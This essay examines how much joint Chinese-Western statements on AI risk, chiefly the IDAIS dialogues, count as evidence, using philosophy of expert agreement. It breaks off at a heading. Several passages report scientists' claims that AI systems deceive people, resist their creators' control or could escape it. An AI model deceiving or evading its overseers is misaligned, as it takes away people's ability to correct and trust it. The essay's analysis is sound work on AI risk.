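# Joint statements on AI risk by Chinese and Western scientists, and how much their agreement counts as evidence

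## Why people cite Chinese scientists on AI risk, and what has to be judged

Since 2023, senior artificial intelligence researchers from China and Western countries have signed a series of joint statements warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of these warnings concern loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Others concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), five meetings held from 2023 to 2026. The signatories at the first meeting wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Their statement was published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a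 research group at Berkeley.

People who cite joint statements on AI risk often give the Chinese signatures extra weight. China and the United States are rivals, and their scientists answer to different governments and are funded from different sources, so agreement between them seems like better evidence than another signature from California. That may be right, but it depends on facts about the signatories that the statements don't include.

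### A list of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese warnings about AI. The July 2026 version has twelve entries on three pages. In it, President Xi Jinping calls for measures "to forestall loss of control", and China's ambassador to the United Nations compares AI to "a runaway wild horse". Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, predicts that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tells the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

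MIRI presents all this as proof of a Chinese "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". It needs that conclusion because the draft treaty its governance team published in November 2025 cannot work without China. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the United States and China would jointly ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. By 2025, about thirty models had already passed ten times that limit. Smaller runs above a monitoring threshold would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

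The usual objection to any such plan is that China would never go along. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. People cite Chinese warnings to answer the claim that China won't slow down. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause gives the same reply, citing productive talks with Chinese scientists and Xi's expressions of concern.

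MIRI's memo lists only favourable signals, as its title indicates. On 14 September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about an essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued for a global slowdown. Guo spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). When MIRI updated its list a month later, it added a different item from that September, a warning about self-improving AI from TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI, but left out Guo's remark. The remark was not a plain refusal, since Amodei had also called for continued limits on chip sales to China and the ministry's answer included an appeal for all parties to work together. But someone who read only the memo would not know there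 was a remark to interpret.

The entries also overlap. Zeng Yi appears in four of the twelve, as a leader of China's AI safety institute, a speaker at the Security Council, a signatory of two open letters and a guest on a panel in Washington. Some entries have also needed fixing. The April version of MIRI's memo relied on a 2024 article in *The Economist*, which took a Communist Party document from July of that year as a sign that Xi shared the fears of AI "doomers". By July 2026, MIRI had replaced the article with Xi's own speech.

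The party document was weak support in any case. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reviewed it and the commentaries that followed. He found that the official explainer dealt with jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the party newspaper came closer to the dangers that worry Western researchers. He also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about runaway systems, hackers or politically sensitive text.

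### Two conclusions that get mixed

A Chinese warning about AI can be taken as evidence that the danger is real or that China would cooperate in reducing it. Speakers easily move from one conclusion to the other. In late April 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Western and two Chinese academics, and Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* gives the transcript. Sanders first asked whether the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and whether Andrew Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of "existential risks". Zeng Yi sided with the two scientists. Having cited Yao as evidence about the technology, Sanders turned to diplomacy in his next question, asking the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan whether the countries of the world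 had come together effectively to meet the threat. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the account by the Chinese hosts, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, combines the two subjects in its headline.

The critics Pekingnology quotes objected to the diplomacy. *The Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Someone could agree with both and still think Yao is right about the danger.

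Examples of concern about AI risk without cooperation are easy to find. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The essay does not call for slowing down (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Two months earlier Xi and Donald Trump had agreed in Washington on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side agreed to slow anything (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find official pushback, and also find that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it outright. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, makes the general point by analogy, arguing that regulating nuclear power stations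 does not show that a country would give up nuclear weapons.

A country can also cooperate on AI risk without being concerned about it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the British summit of November 2023, but Sheehan reads the signature cautiously, because Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making and signing kept them involved. The pause supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue argues that China also gains more from a pause than the leading country does, because it is behind, which gives it a reason to negotiate whether or not AI is dangerous.

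The two conclusions also need evidence from different people. Xi's speech is good evidence about Chinese policy but very poor evidence about how neural networks behave, a subject on which Xi has no special knowledge. Yao's opinion is good evidence about neural networks but only limited evidence about policy. As Sheehan explains, senior academics in China sit on the government's advisory bodies and often have more influence there than their American counterparts have in Washington, but Yao cannot commit the state to anything. Six of MIRI's twelve entries come from the Chinese government or its officials, which suits the memo's purpose. Those six are close to irrelevant to whether the danger is real, so only the scientists' entries are useful evidence on that question.

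Sheehan now relies little on agreement between governments. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he expects each country to act on AI risk for its own reasons, whatever the other does. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk very seriously, he writes, the Americans "can't just take their word for it". He thinks talks can reveal whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke draws a similar distinction in a 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review. She writes that China already takes the risks seriously, and that the hard part is persuading its officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back.

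When people treat agreement across rival systems as especially strong evidence, they mean evidence for the first conclusion, that the danger is real. Willingness to cooperate matters here only as a possible motive for signing.

### How an endorsement can be evidence

Suppose a car hits a cyclist at a crossing, and a witness tells the police that the driver ran a red light. His report is evidence because he is more likely to say this if the light was red than if it was green. The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If witnesses like him say "red" 80% of the time when the light was red and 20% of the time when it was green, the ratio is 4. If the ratio were 1, his report would not be evidence either way, even if he were honest.

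An endorsement is a public act, such as signing a statement, by which a person backs a claim or a policy. Its weight as evidence that AI is dangerous depends on how much less likely the person would have been to sign if AI were not dangerous. If they would have signed either way, their signature is not evidence of danger, even if they have won a Turing Award.

Suppose a second witness also says "red". If she stood on the opposite corner and has spoken to nobody, her report is worth about as much as his. But if she wasn't really looking and is repeating what he told her before the police arrived, she would have said "red" whatever the colour of the light, so her report adds nothing to his. Someone reading only the police notes couldn't tell which of these had happened.

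In the good case the witnesses have **conditional independence**, which means that once you know the truth and every influence they share, you learn nothing more about one person's opinion from hearing the other's. The independence is only conditional because honest witnesses tend to agree, having seen the same light. The police want agreement that comes from the light, but have to worry about agreement that would have come about without it.

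A **common cause** is something that influences several people's opinions at once. A passer-by at the crossing who shouted that the driver had jumped the lights could be one. Scientists might all be influenced by the same funder, widely read paper or official government position.

One kind of common cause is **shared evidence**, and there is nothing disreputable about it. If both witnesses made up their minds by watching the same dashcam clip, the clip may be excellent and both may be right, but the police still have only one clip to go on. For the joint statements, shared evidence means the papers, experiments and arguments that signatories in different countries have all relied on, and there is a good deal of it. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese technical papers on AI safety often built on work done at Western universities, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks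 from AI?* describes many Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, as closely engaged with the international debate on X and similar platforms.

Lastly, the cyclist's lawyer may have interviewed thirty bystanders and brought to court only the two who said "red". This is a **selection effect**, a distortion that arises when someone chooses the people we hear from for their views, or when those people choose themselves. It can happen even if the witnesses never met. MIRI's memo is openly selective. Joint statements are affected too, because a scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to attend the meeting and no reason to sign.

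### The assumption at its strongest

The best argument for citing Chinese scientists is that their agreement can test rival explanations for the Western warnings, which is stronger evidence than a count of countries or signatures. People who doubt those warnings usually attribute them to something like Silicon Valley culture, the money of a few donors, or companies that profit from making their products sound powerful. Each explanation predicts alarm in the places its cause reaches. If equally competent people raise the same alarm where the cause is absent, the explanation fails there and becomes somewhat less credible as an account of the Western warnings too.

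Thorbecke (2026) comes close to this argument in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, where she writes that the risks China itself faces make it harder to write off the furor "as a distinctly American obsession". The argument is stronger if Chinese scientists have something to lose by speaking. They might, because policy advisers in China often invoke a party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

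In this form, the assumption requires only that the particular bias in question has not spread between Chinese and Western scientists, even if they know one another. That modest condition can still fail, because a bias can spread through people who trained abroad or through papers everyone reads. Different local pressures can also produce the same statement, if an American is rewarded for alarm and a Chinese colleague for taking part in an international event. At the Sanders panel, Zeng Yi supported his answer by mentioning a statement on superintelligence that he, Xue Lan and the American panellist Max Tegmark had all backed, so three of the four guests had already agreed in public before the panel.

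### The questions to answer

To judge how much the joint statements count as evidence, a reader has to answer several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. When does agreement between separate groups count for more than agreement within one group? Philosophers have argued about the conditions.
2. What did the scientists at the five IDAIS meetings sign, and who were they? Saying that AI "may" pose a risk commits a signatory to less than naming red lines, the AI behaviours or uses that must never be allowed.
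3. Which other documents carry both Chinese and Western names, and do they bring in new people or the same ones again?
4. Do the signatories speak for their colleagues? At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Sheehan reports, Yao urged a rapid shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen, another eminent computer scientist, thought AI with general human-level abilities a distant possibility.
5. What do the signatories have in common, in training, funding and reading? Yao spent thirty years at American universities.
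6. What does each political system reward scientists for saying, and what does it discourage? Logogram warns that a prominent Chinese expert may sometimes be repeating an assigned message, but also that most of the remarks it covers were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, which would be an odd way to deceive foreigners.
7. Have laboratories in China and the West found the same dangerous behaviour in separate experiments?
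8. How well did earlier warnings signed across political divides, such as those of the Cold War, hold up?
9. What likelihood ratio is reasonable for a joint statement, after allowing for common causes and selection?
10. How far should that ratio move someone who began in doubt, and which claims about AI does it leave untouched?

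## When agreement between separate groups is stronger evidence

Philosophers usually approach this question by imagining a layperson who has to decide which experts to believe but cannot follow their technical arguments. The standard starting point is Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Goldman thought it was often a mistake for the layperson to count the experts on each side. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically. In both cases, hearing from one more person gives no further reason to believe the claim.

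### Followers who would agree anyway

Goldman supported the examples with a short proof. Let H be a claim that two experts, X and Y, both believe. Writing X for "X believes H" and Y for "Y believes H", the likelihood ratio for the pair is a product:

P(X and Y | H true) / P(X and Y | H false) = [P(X | H true) / P(X | H false)] × [P(Y | X, H true) / P(Y | X, H false)]

The left-hand bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone. The right-hand bracket is what Y adds, the chance that Y agrees with X when X is right divided by the chance that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, both chances are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the ratio does not change.

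This is true even if the follower isn't perfectly loyal. Someone might go along with X 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent. As long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a thousand people like them. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y's agreement therefore adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief without X, as when two eyewitnesses stand in different places or two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, thought of objections that X had missed, and found that the objections failed. Y then got the idea from X but could have ended up rejecting it. Goldman requires only partial conditional independence, so the experts can know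 one another.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when we know nothing about how experts came to agree, we may treat them as independent until we have some reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. If Goldman is right, anyone who uses the number of agreeing experts as evidence first has to show that they formed their opinions independently.

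### Followers who check

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt explain his main example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate. Sensible people in a town all repeat one forecaster's prediction that tomorrow will be cold. They know no meteorology, but they know that the forecaster has a good record. They may still be good judges of meteorologists, so a newcomer who hears them has more reason to expect a cold day.

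Coady is right about the newcomer, but his example fits Goldman's formula better than he allows. The newcomer doesn't know whether the forecaster is any good. If the forecaster is good, the prediction is more likely to be true, and the townspeople are also more likely to be following it. So from the newcomer's position, the townspeople are more likely to agree with a true forecast than with a false one, and the right-hand bracket is above 1. But their agreement is evidence only of the forecaster's reliability, so once the newcomer has seen the forecaster's record, it adds no further evidence about tomorrow's weather.

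Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and answers. She distinguishes people who rely on a source uncritically, like parrots, from people who assess its reliability, watch for signs of error, and compare what they hear with what they already believe. She calls the second attitude autonomous dependence and argues that it adds support even when a belief rests entirely on someone else's word. She agrees that a parrot adds nothing, but only because a parrot is irrational and so isn't the equal of the other experts. She sees no need for a special rule about dependence to explain this.

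Barnett tests this with a logic exam. Chad copies his answer from Beth, who gets five out of six problems right. Suppose Chad checks what he copies, catches half of Beth's mistakes, and never changes a correct answer. He then agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, so by Goldman's formula his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right. If he had solved the problem alone and was as good as Beth, his agreement would multiply the odds by 5. If he had copied blindly, it would leave them unchanged. Lackey is right that checking counts, but a checker's agreement can be much weaker evidence than agreement from someone who did the work separately.

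It also matters whether the check ever changes anything. Barnett argues that if we know Chad looks over every copied answer and has never changed one, we could have predicted his agreement in advance, so it gives us no evidence. Goldman had already allowed for a follower who might have refused, so the three philosophers disagree less on this point than the dispute suggests.

In Barnett's other main example, nobody copies anyone. One method of telling a chick's sex relies on how it moves its head, and another on how it struts. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Millions of people judge a chick to be male by its strut, while Dawn judges it to be female by its head movements. Even if the millions discovered their method separately and never met, their opinions are not independent, because they all reason in the same way. Together they count only as much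 as one person's opinion, so Dawn's balances them.

Barnett concludes that agreement adds nothing when we could have predicted it with certainty. But agreement we couldn't have predicted can also add nothing, as another of his cases shows. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless the die comes up six, in which case he writes the opposite. We can't predict with certainty what he will write, but his answer gives us information only about the die. Someone's agreement counts as evidence only if their chance of disagreeing depends on whether the claim is true, as in Goldman's formula.

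### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. It also assumes that the votes are independent of each other, given the correct answer. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

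The problem is the assumption of independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call "notoriously violated". Their companion paper, *Independent Opinions?* (2013), traces the violations to common causes. On a sunny day, for example, every juror may see more good in the defendant. One vote to acquit then makes another more likely, even if the jurors have not spoken to one another, because both votes depend on the weather.

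Shared evidence can have the same effect. Jurors did not see the crime, so they can rely only on evidence such as fingerprints and witness testimony. If all the witnesses lie, nearly every juror will be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a team of doctors wants to know whether a woman is pregnant, and the test gives a rare false negative. Even if the doctors all reason correctly from the result, they will all be wrong, and so will any other doctors who rely on it.

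Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prove a different theorem. They hold fixed the correct answer and every common cause, and call the combination the "problem". In easy problems, the evidence and circumstances favour the truth, and each person is right with some probability p above a half. In hard problems, the evidence is misleading, and each person is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy, rather than certainty. If pregnancy tests mislead in one case out of fifty and doctors have only the test result, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, whether there are a thousand doctors or a million.

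A larger group can do worse than one person. The theorem assumes that people are as good on easy problems as they are bad on hard ones, and according to the paper, larger groups may lose their advantage without that assumption. Suppose 60 per cent of problems are easy, and that people are right 90 per cent of the time on those and 40 per cent of the time on the hard ones. One person is then right 70 per cent of the time. A very large group gets almost every easy problem right, but it gets almost every hard one wrong because the people with the right answer are outvoted. The group is therefore right only about 60 per cent of the time.

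Extra readers of the same evidence can still be useful. A second doctor may notice that the first misread the test. But once several doctors have read it the same way, a misreading is unlikely, and the test's own error rate limits how confident they can be. Greater confidence requires another test, preferably one that fails for different reasons.

These theorems also require the question to have an objectively correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe in *Jury Theorems* as the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Whether a woman is pregnant has a correct answer, but whether her country should spend more on maternity care may not. People who sign a recommendation may agree about the facts, about what to do, or both, and the theorems apply most clearly to agreement about the facts.

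### Varied evidence and its exceptions

Philosophers of science call the idea behind trying a different kind of test the **variety-of-evidence thesis**. According to the thesis, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does, if everything else is equal. Scientists often behave as if this were true. When physicists in the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, they said they were looking forward to independent measurements. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) uses their case to examine whether the thesis holds.

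Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had found an exception to the rule that separate sources give better evidence, using a model that Claveau reproduces in simplified form. A source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source reports "yes" with probability a, whatever the truth is. Two yeses from a single source asked twice are better evidence than one yes from each of two separate sources whenever (1 − r) × (1 − a) is more than a half. This happens when we have little trust in the sources and an unreliable one would seldom say yes.

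This is because an unreliable source in this model makes a fresh guess each time. If it rarely guesses yes, it will very rarely do so twice in a row. Two yeses therefore suggest that the source isn't guessing, which also makes the hypothesis more credible.

Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. If an economist computes the same correlation twice from the same data, the answer will be the same both times, however misleading it is. If OPERA had repeated its experiment with the same fault in its equipment, the neutrinos would have looked too fast again. Claveau therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source has a fixed bias, towards yes with probability a and otherwise towards no. In this model, asking the same source again is useless, and two separate sources are always better than one source asked twice.

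Claveau's formulas give the following likelihood ratios if each source has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable.

| Evidence | Unreliable sources say yes 10% of the time | Unreliable sources say yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Two yeses from one source that guesses afresh when unreliable | 26 | 1.3 |
| Two yeses from one source with a fixed bias when unreliable | 3.5 | 1.3 |
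| Two yeses from separate sources | 12.3 | 1.6 |

Agreement between separate sources adds little evidence if each would probably have agreed even if the claim were false. For example, if assistants in two rival clothes shops both tell a customer that a coat suits him, their agreement is weak evidence that it does, because each wants to make a sale.

Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, a little more independence can sometimes weaken the evidence. This happens only when each source has less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable, and in about 2 per cent of the possible combinations of values in the model. In some of these cases, a second yes counts against the hypothesis. Other philosophers have disputed how Claveau measures partial independence, and some think the thesis fails in more cases than these and is only a rule of thumb. These disputed exceptions matter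 less in practice than the contrast in the table, because we can usually tell whether a source had a reason to say yes.

### Ruling out rival explanations

*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) shows that independence alone doesn't make agreement reliable. Finnur Dellsén had offered a proof that a hypothesis is more likely to be true when experts who decide for themselves agree on it than when experts who influence one another do. People who influence one another agree more often in general. Dellsén assumed that both groups were equally likely to agree on the hypothesis if it was true, so all the extra agreement had to come when it was false. Wright points out that we could just as well assume the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, which would reverse the result. The mathematics can't settle which assumption is right, so we need to know what independent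 experts do that makes mistakes less likely.

Wright argues that experts with different skills and knowledge can challenge a hypothesis from more directions. Ten identical experts deciding alone are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Two experts with different training may do better even if they talk, because each may rule out an alternative that the other could not. Their conversation can help by exposing a mistake, but it does harm if one simply gives in to the other.

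This idea applies to evidence of all kinds. Paul Horwich proposed that varied evidence is valuable because it can count against rival hypotheses. According to *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, his approach supports the variety-of-evidence thesis, but only within a fairly narrow domain. Jonah Schupbach developed a similar account in 2018 for results that scientists obtain by several methods. On his account, a new method helps if it can distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that the earlier methods left open.

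One rival explanation for OPERA's neutrino measurements, later officially accepted, was a fault in its detector. Repeating the experiment with the same detector could not have ruled that out. A second team, ICARUS, had its own detector, so a matching result would have been strong evidence against such a fault. But both teams used the same neutrino beam from CERN, so a problem with the beam could have misled them both. It therefore makes little sense to ask how independent the two experiments were without specifying the possible error, such as a detector fault or a problem with the beam.

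We can write the same idea into the likelihood ratio. The bottom half of the ratio is the probability of getting all the reports if the claim is false. If R1, R2 and so on are the different ways in which that might happen, it is a sum:

P(reports | H false) = P(R1 | H false) × P(reports | R1, H false) + P(R2 | H false) × P(reports | R2, H false) + …

A new report strengthens the case by shrinking one or more of these terms, but shrinking a term that is already tiny adds almost nothing. The largest remaining term limits the ratio, however many people agree. For the doctors, that term was the chance of a misleading test.

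Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If a company has sponsored nine favourable reports and then sponsors a tenth, its influence could still explain all ten. A single favourable report from a nonprofit does more to rule out that explanation, although both sponsors might have relied on the same flawed trial.

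The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the rival explanations. If nobody has considered a source of error, agreement may do nothing to rule it out. Varied sources offer some protection because they may happen to rule out errors that no one had in mind, but it's hard to say how much.

### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Boaz Miller applied similar reasoning to whole scientific communities in 2013. Scientists may agree because they know something, but they may also agree because they share a prejudice or a common enemy. Miller argued that we should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gave three conditions for this. The first is social calibration, meaning that the scientists use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. The second is that several different lines of evidence appear to support the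 conclusion. The third is social diversity, meaning that the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests, so one group's bias is a poor explanation of the agreement.

Groups with different backgrounds may be less likely to make the same mistakes, but they may also use the same words to mean different things. Two inspectors may both report that a river is polluted when one means sewage and the other means mercury, so they agree only on the word. If they had trained in the same laboratory, they would probably mean the same thing, but they might also overlook the same pollutants. Agreement between very different groups therefore has to be checked to make sure everyone has agreed to the same claim, which is usually true of colleagues.

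Diversity also helps only against biases that differ between the groups. Volcanologists in Italy, Japan and Indonesia have different governments and funders, so their agreement is good evidence against a national bias. But they all benefit when the public takes volcanoes seriously. Goldman warned that this kind of bias can affect an entire field, since researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Adding volcanologists from ten more countries would not rule out this shared bias. Agreement from a geologist whose budget shrinks when volcanology grows would be stronger evidence.

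### The rival-explanation test

These arguments lead to a question that we can ask about every name on a joint statement: **which rival explanation would this signature rule out?**

Suppose engineers from a consulting firm sign a letter saying a dam is likely to fail in the next large flood. If the dam is sound, someone may have made an arithmetic mistake, the firm may want the repair contract, the survey everyone relied on may be faulty, or engineers in general may prefer raising a false alarm to missing a real danger. Further signatures can make some of these explanations less likely, depending on who signs.

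| New signatory | What the signature helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague at the firm who redid the calculations | An arithmetical mistake | The contract, the survey, professional caution |
| A foreign engineer who cannot bid for the work and read the same survey | The contract | The survey, professional caution |
| A local competitor who carried out a new survey | The faulty survey | The contract, professional caution |
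| The dam owner's engineer, whose employer would pay for repairs and who read the same survey | The contract | The survey, some professional caution |

We fill in such a table by imagining that the dam is sound and the rival explanation is correct, then asking whether this person would still have signed. The foreign engineer's signature helps to rule out the contract as the explanation only if she would probably have refused to sign a letter that was wrong. If she signs every letter about dam safety, or signed this one to get invited to a conference, her signature adds little. How much it adds also depends on how plausible the rival explanation was. If nobody had good reason to suspect the firm of wanting the contract, there was little suspicion for her to remove.

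How the signatories were chosen also matters. If the organisers of a statement calling a dam unsafe approached only people who had already said it was, every signature was predictable, and we have to look instead at how each person first reached that opinion.

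## The five IDAIS statements and who signed them

Each IDAIS statement mixes claims about existing AI systems and what AI may do in future with demands on governments and companies. A reader looking for evidence of danger needs to identify the factual claims before counting the signatories.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell called the first meeting. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, now teaches at Tsinghua. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Russell, of Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook. The meeting ran from 18 to 20 October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, reported that more than twenty scientists and governance experts attended and that some of them signed a joint statement. CHAI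 published it on 31 October with nineteen names.

Its main claim about the future is that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades. The signatories reasoned that advanced models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, that later systems might escape human control altogether, and that even systems that worked as intended could weaken existing institutions. Their claims about the models of 2023 were modest. They said these models produced convincing misinformation and had safety filters that were easy to bypass.

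Most of the text consists of demands. The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked for red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, and called AI safety "a global public good". Those two phrases became the themes of the second and third meetings.

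The Chinese version is firmer than the English. On existential risk, the Chinese has *jiang*, meaning "will", where the English has "may pose". In English, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross red lines, while in Chinese they "must" prove it to get approval. The difference over existential risk is smaller than it looks, because something that will pose a risk may still do no harm. But someone who read only the Chinese would think the signatories were surer than the English suggests. Tsinghua AIR labels the English text as the original.

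### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The hosts were the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. According to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

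IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with the claim that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It then sets out five red lines, under which no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence"
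- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Several of these rules cover what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. A model that could run a damaging cyberattack alone violates the fourth rule even if it has never attacked anyone. The rule about power instead covers actions, and its scope depends on what counts as "unduly".

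Red lines are demands, so they can't be true or false, and the factual claims around them are all about the future. The signatories wanted researchers to work out how to test for each red line before there was "a meaningful risk" of a system crossing it, which implies that in early 2024 they thought there was not yet such a risk. Their other demands included registration of large training runs and a rule that countries could sell AI on world markets only if their regulations met a global standard. They also repeated the request for a third of research budgets.

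### Venice, September 2024

The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, co-hosted the third meeting from 5 to 8 September at its palazzo in Venice, the Casa dei Tre Oci. Former Irish president Mary Robinson and other policymakers joined on the second day, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that losing control of advanced AI, or malicious use of it, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It does not use the word "existential". It also says that "experts agree" that AI at or above human level is likely in the coming decades. Its main claim about the present was that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control such systems.

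In economics, a public good is something, like clean air, that benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it. Calling AI safety a public good is mainly an argument that countries should share the work, whatever the size of the risk. Most of the document consists of demands. The signatories wanted an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, and a rule requiring developers of the most capable models to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. They also wanted research into how countries could check each other's claims. The technology site Futurism reasonably complained that the statement was "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about.

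The official Chinese translation appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). This time the Chinese is more cautious than the English in places. "Experts agree" becomes "experts generally agree", and many of them expect human-level AI "sooner" rather than "imminently". The Ditchley translation erred the other way, so the differences don't suggest a policy of toning the warnings up or down for Chinese readers.

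### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The subject was deception by AI systems.

In a line that IDAIS displays above their names, the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' attempts to control them. "Propensity" adds the claim that these systems tend to do this when they have the chance. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, points out in its *Special Edition* newsletter that earlier IDAIS statements had described the risks as largely in the future. The signatories still hedged their claim about the future; according to Concordia AI, they saw growing evidence that advanced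 systems "may deceive humans and escape our control".

The signatories called for safety checks by developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders could verify. Concordia AI found that much of this echoed the earlier statements. The claim about existing systems was new, and it is the most useful for judging whether the danger is real because experimenters can test it. It is also a modest claim, since "some AI systems" could mean two or three models that behaved badly in artificial tests.

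For each of the first three meetings, IDAIS's website displays a line of English with a Chinese translation beneath it. For Shanghai, the English line is the warning about existing systems, but the Chinese line is about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control "to safeguard human wellbeing". The difference may have been only a matter of layout, but someone skimming the page in Chinese would have seen this aim instead of the warning.

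### London, April 2026

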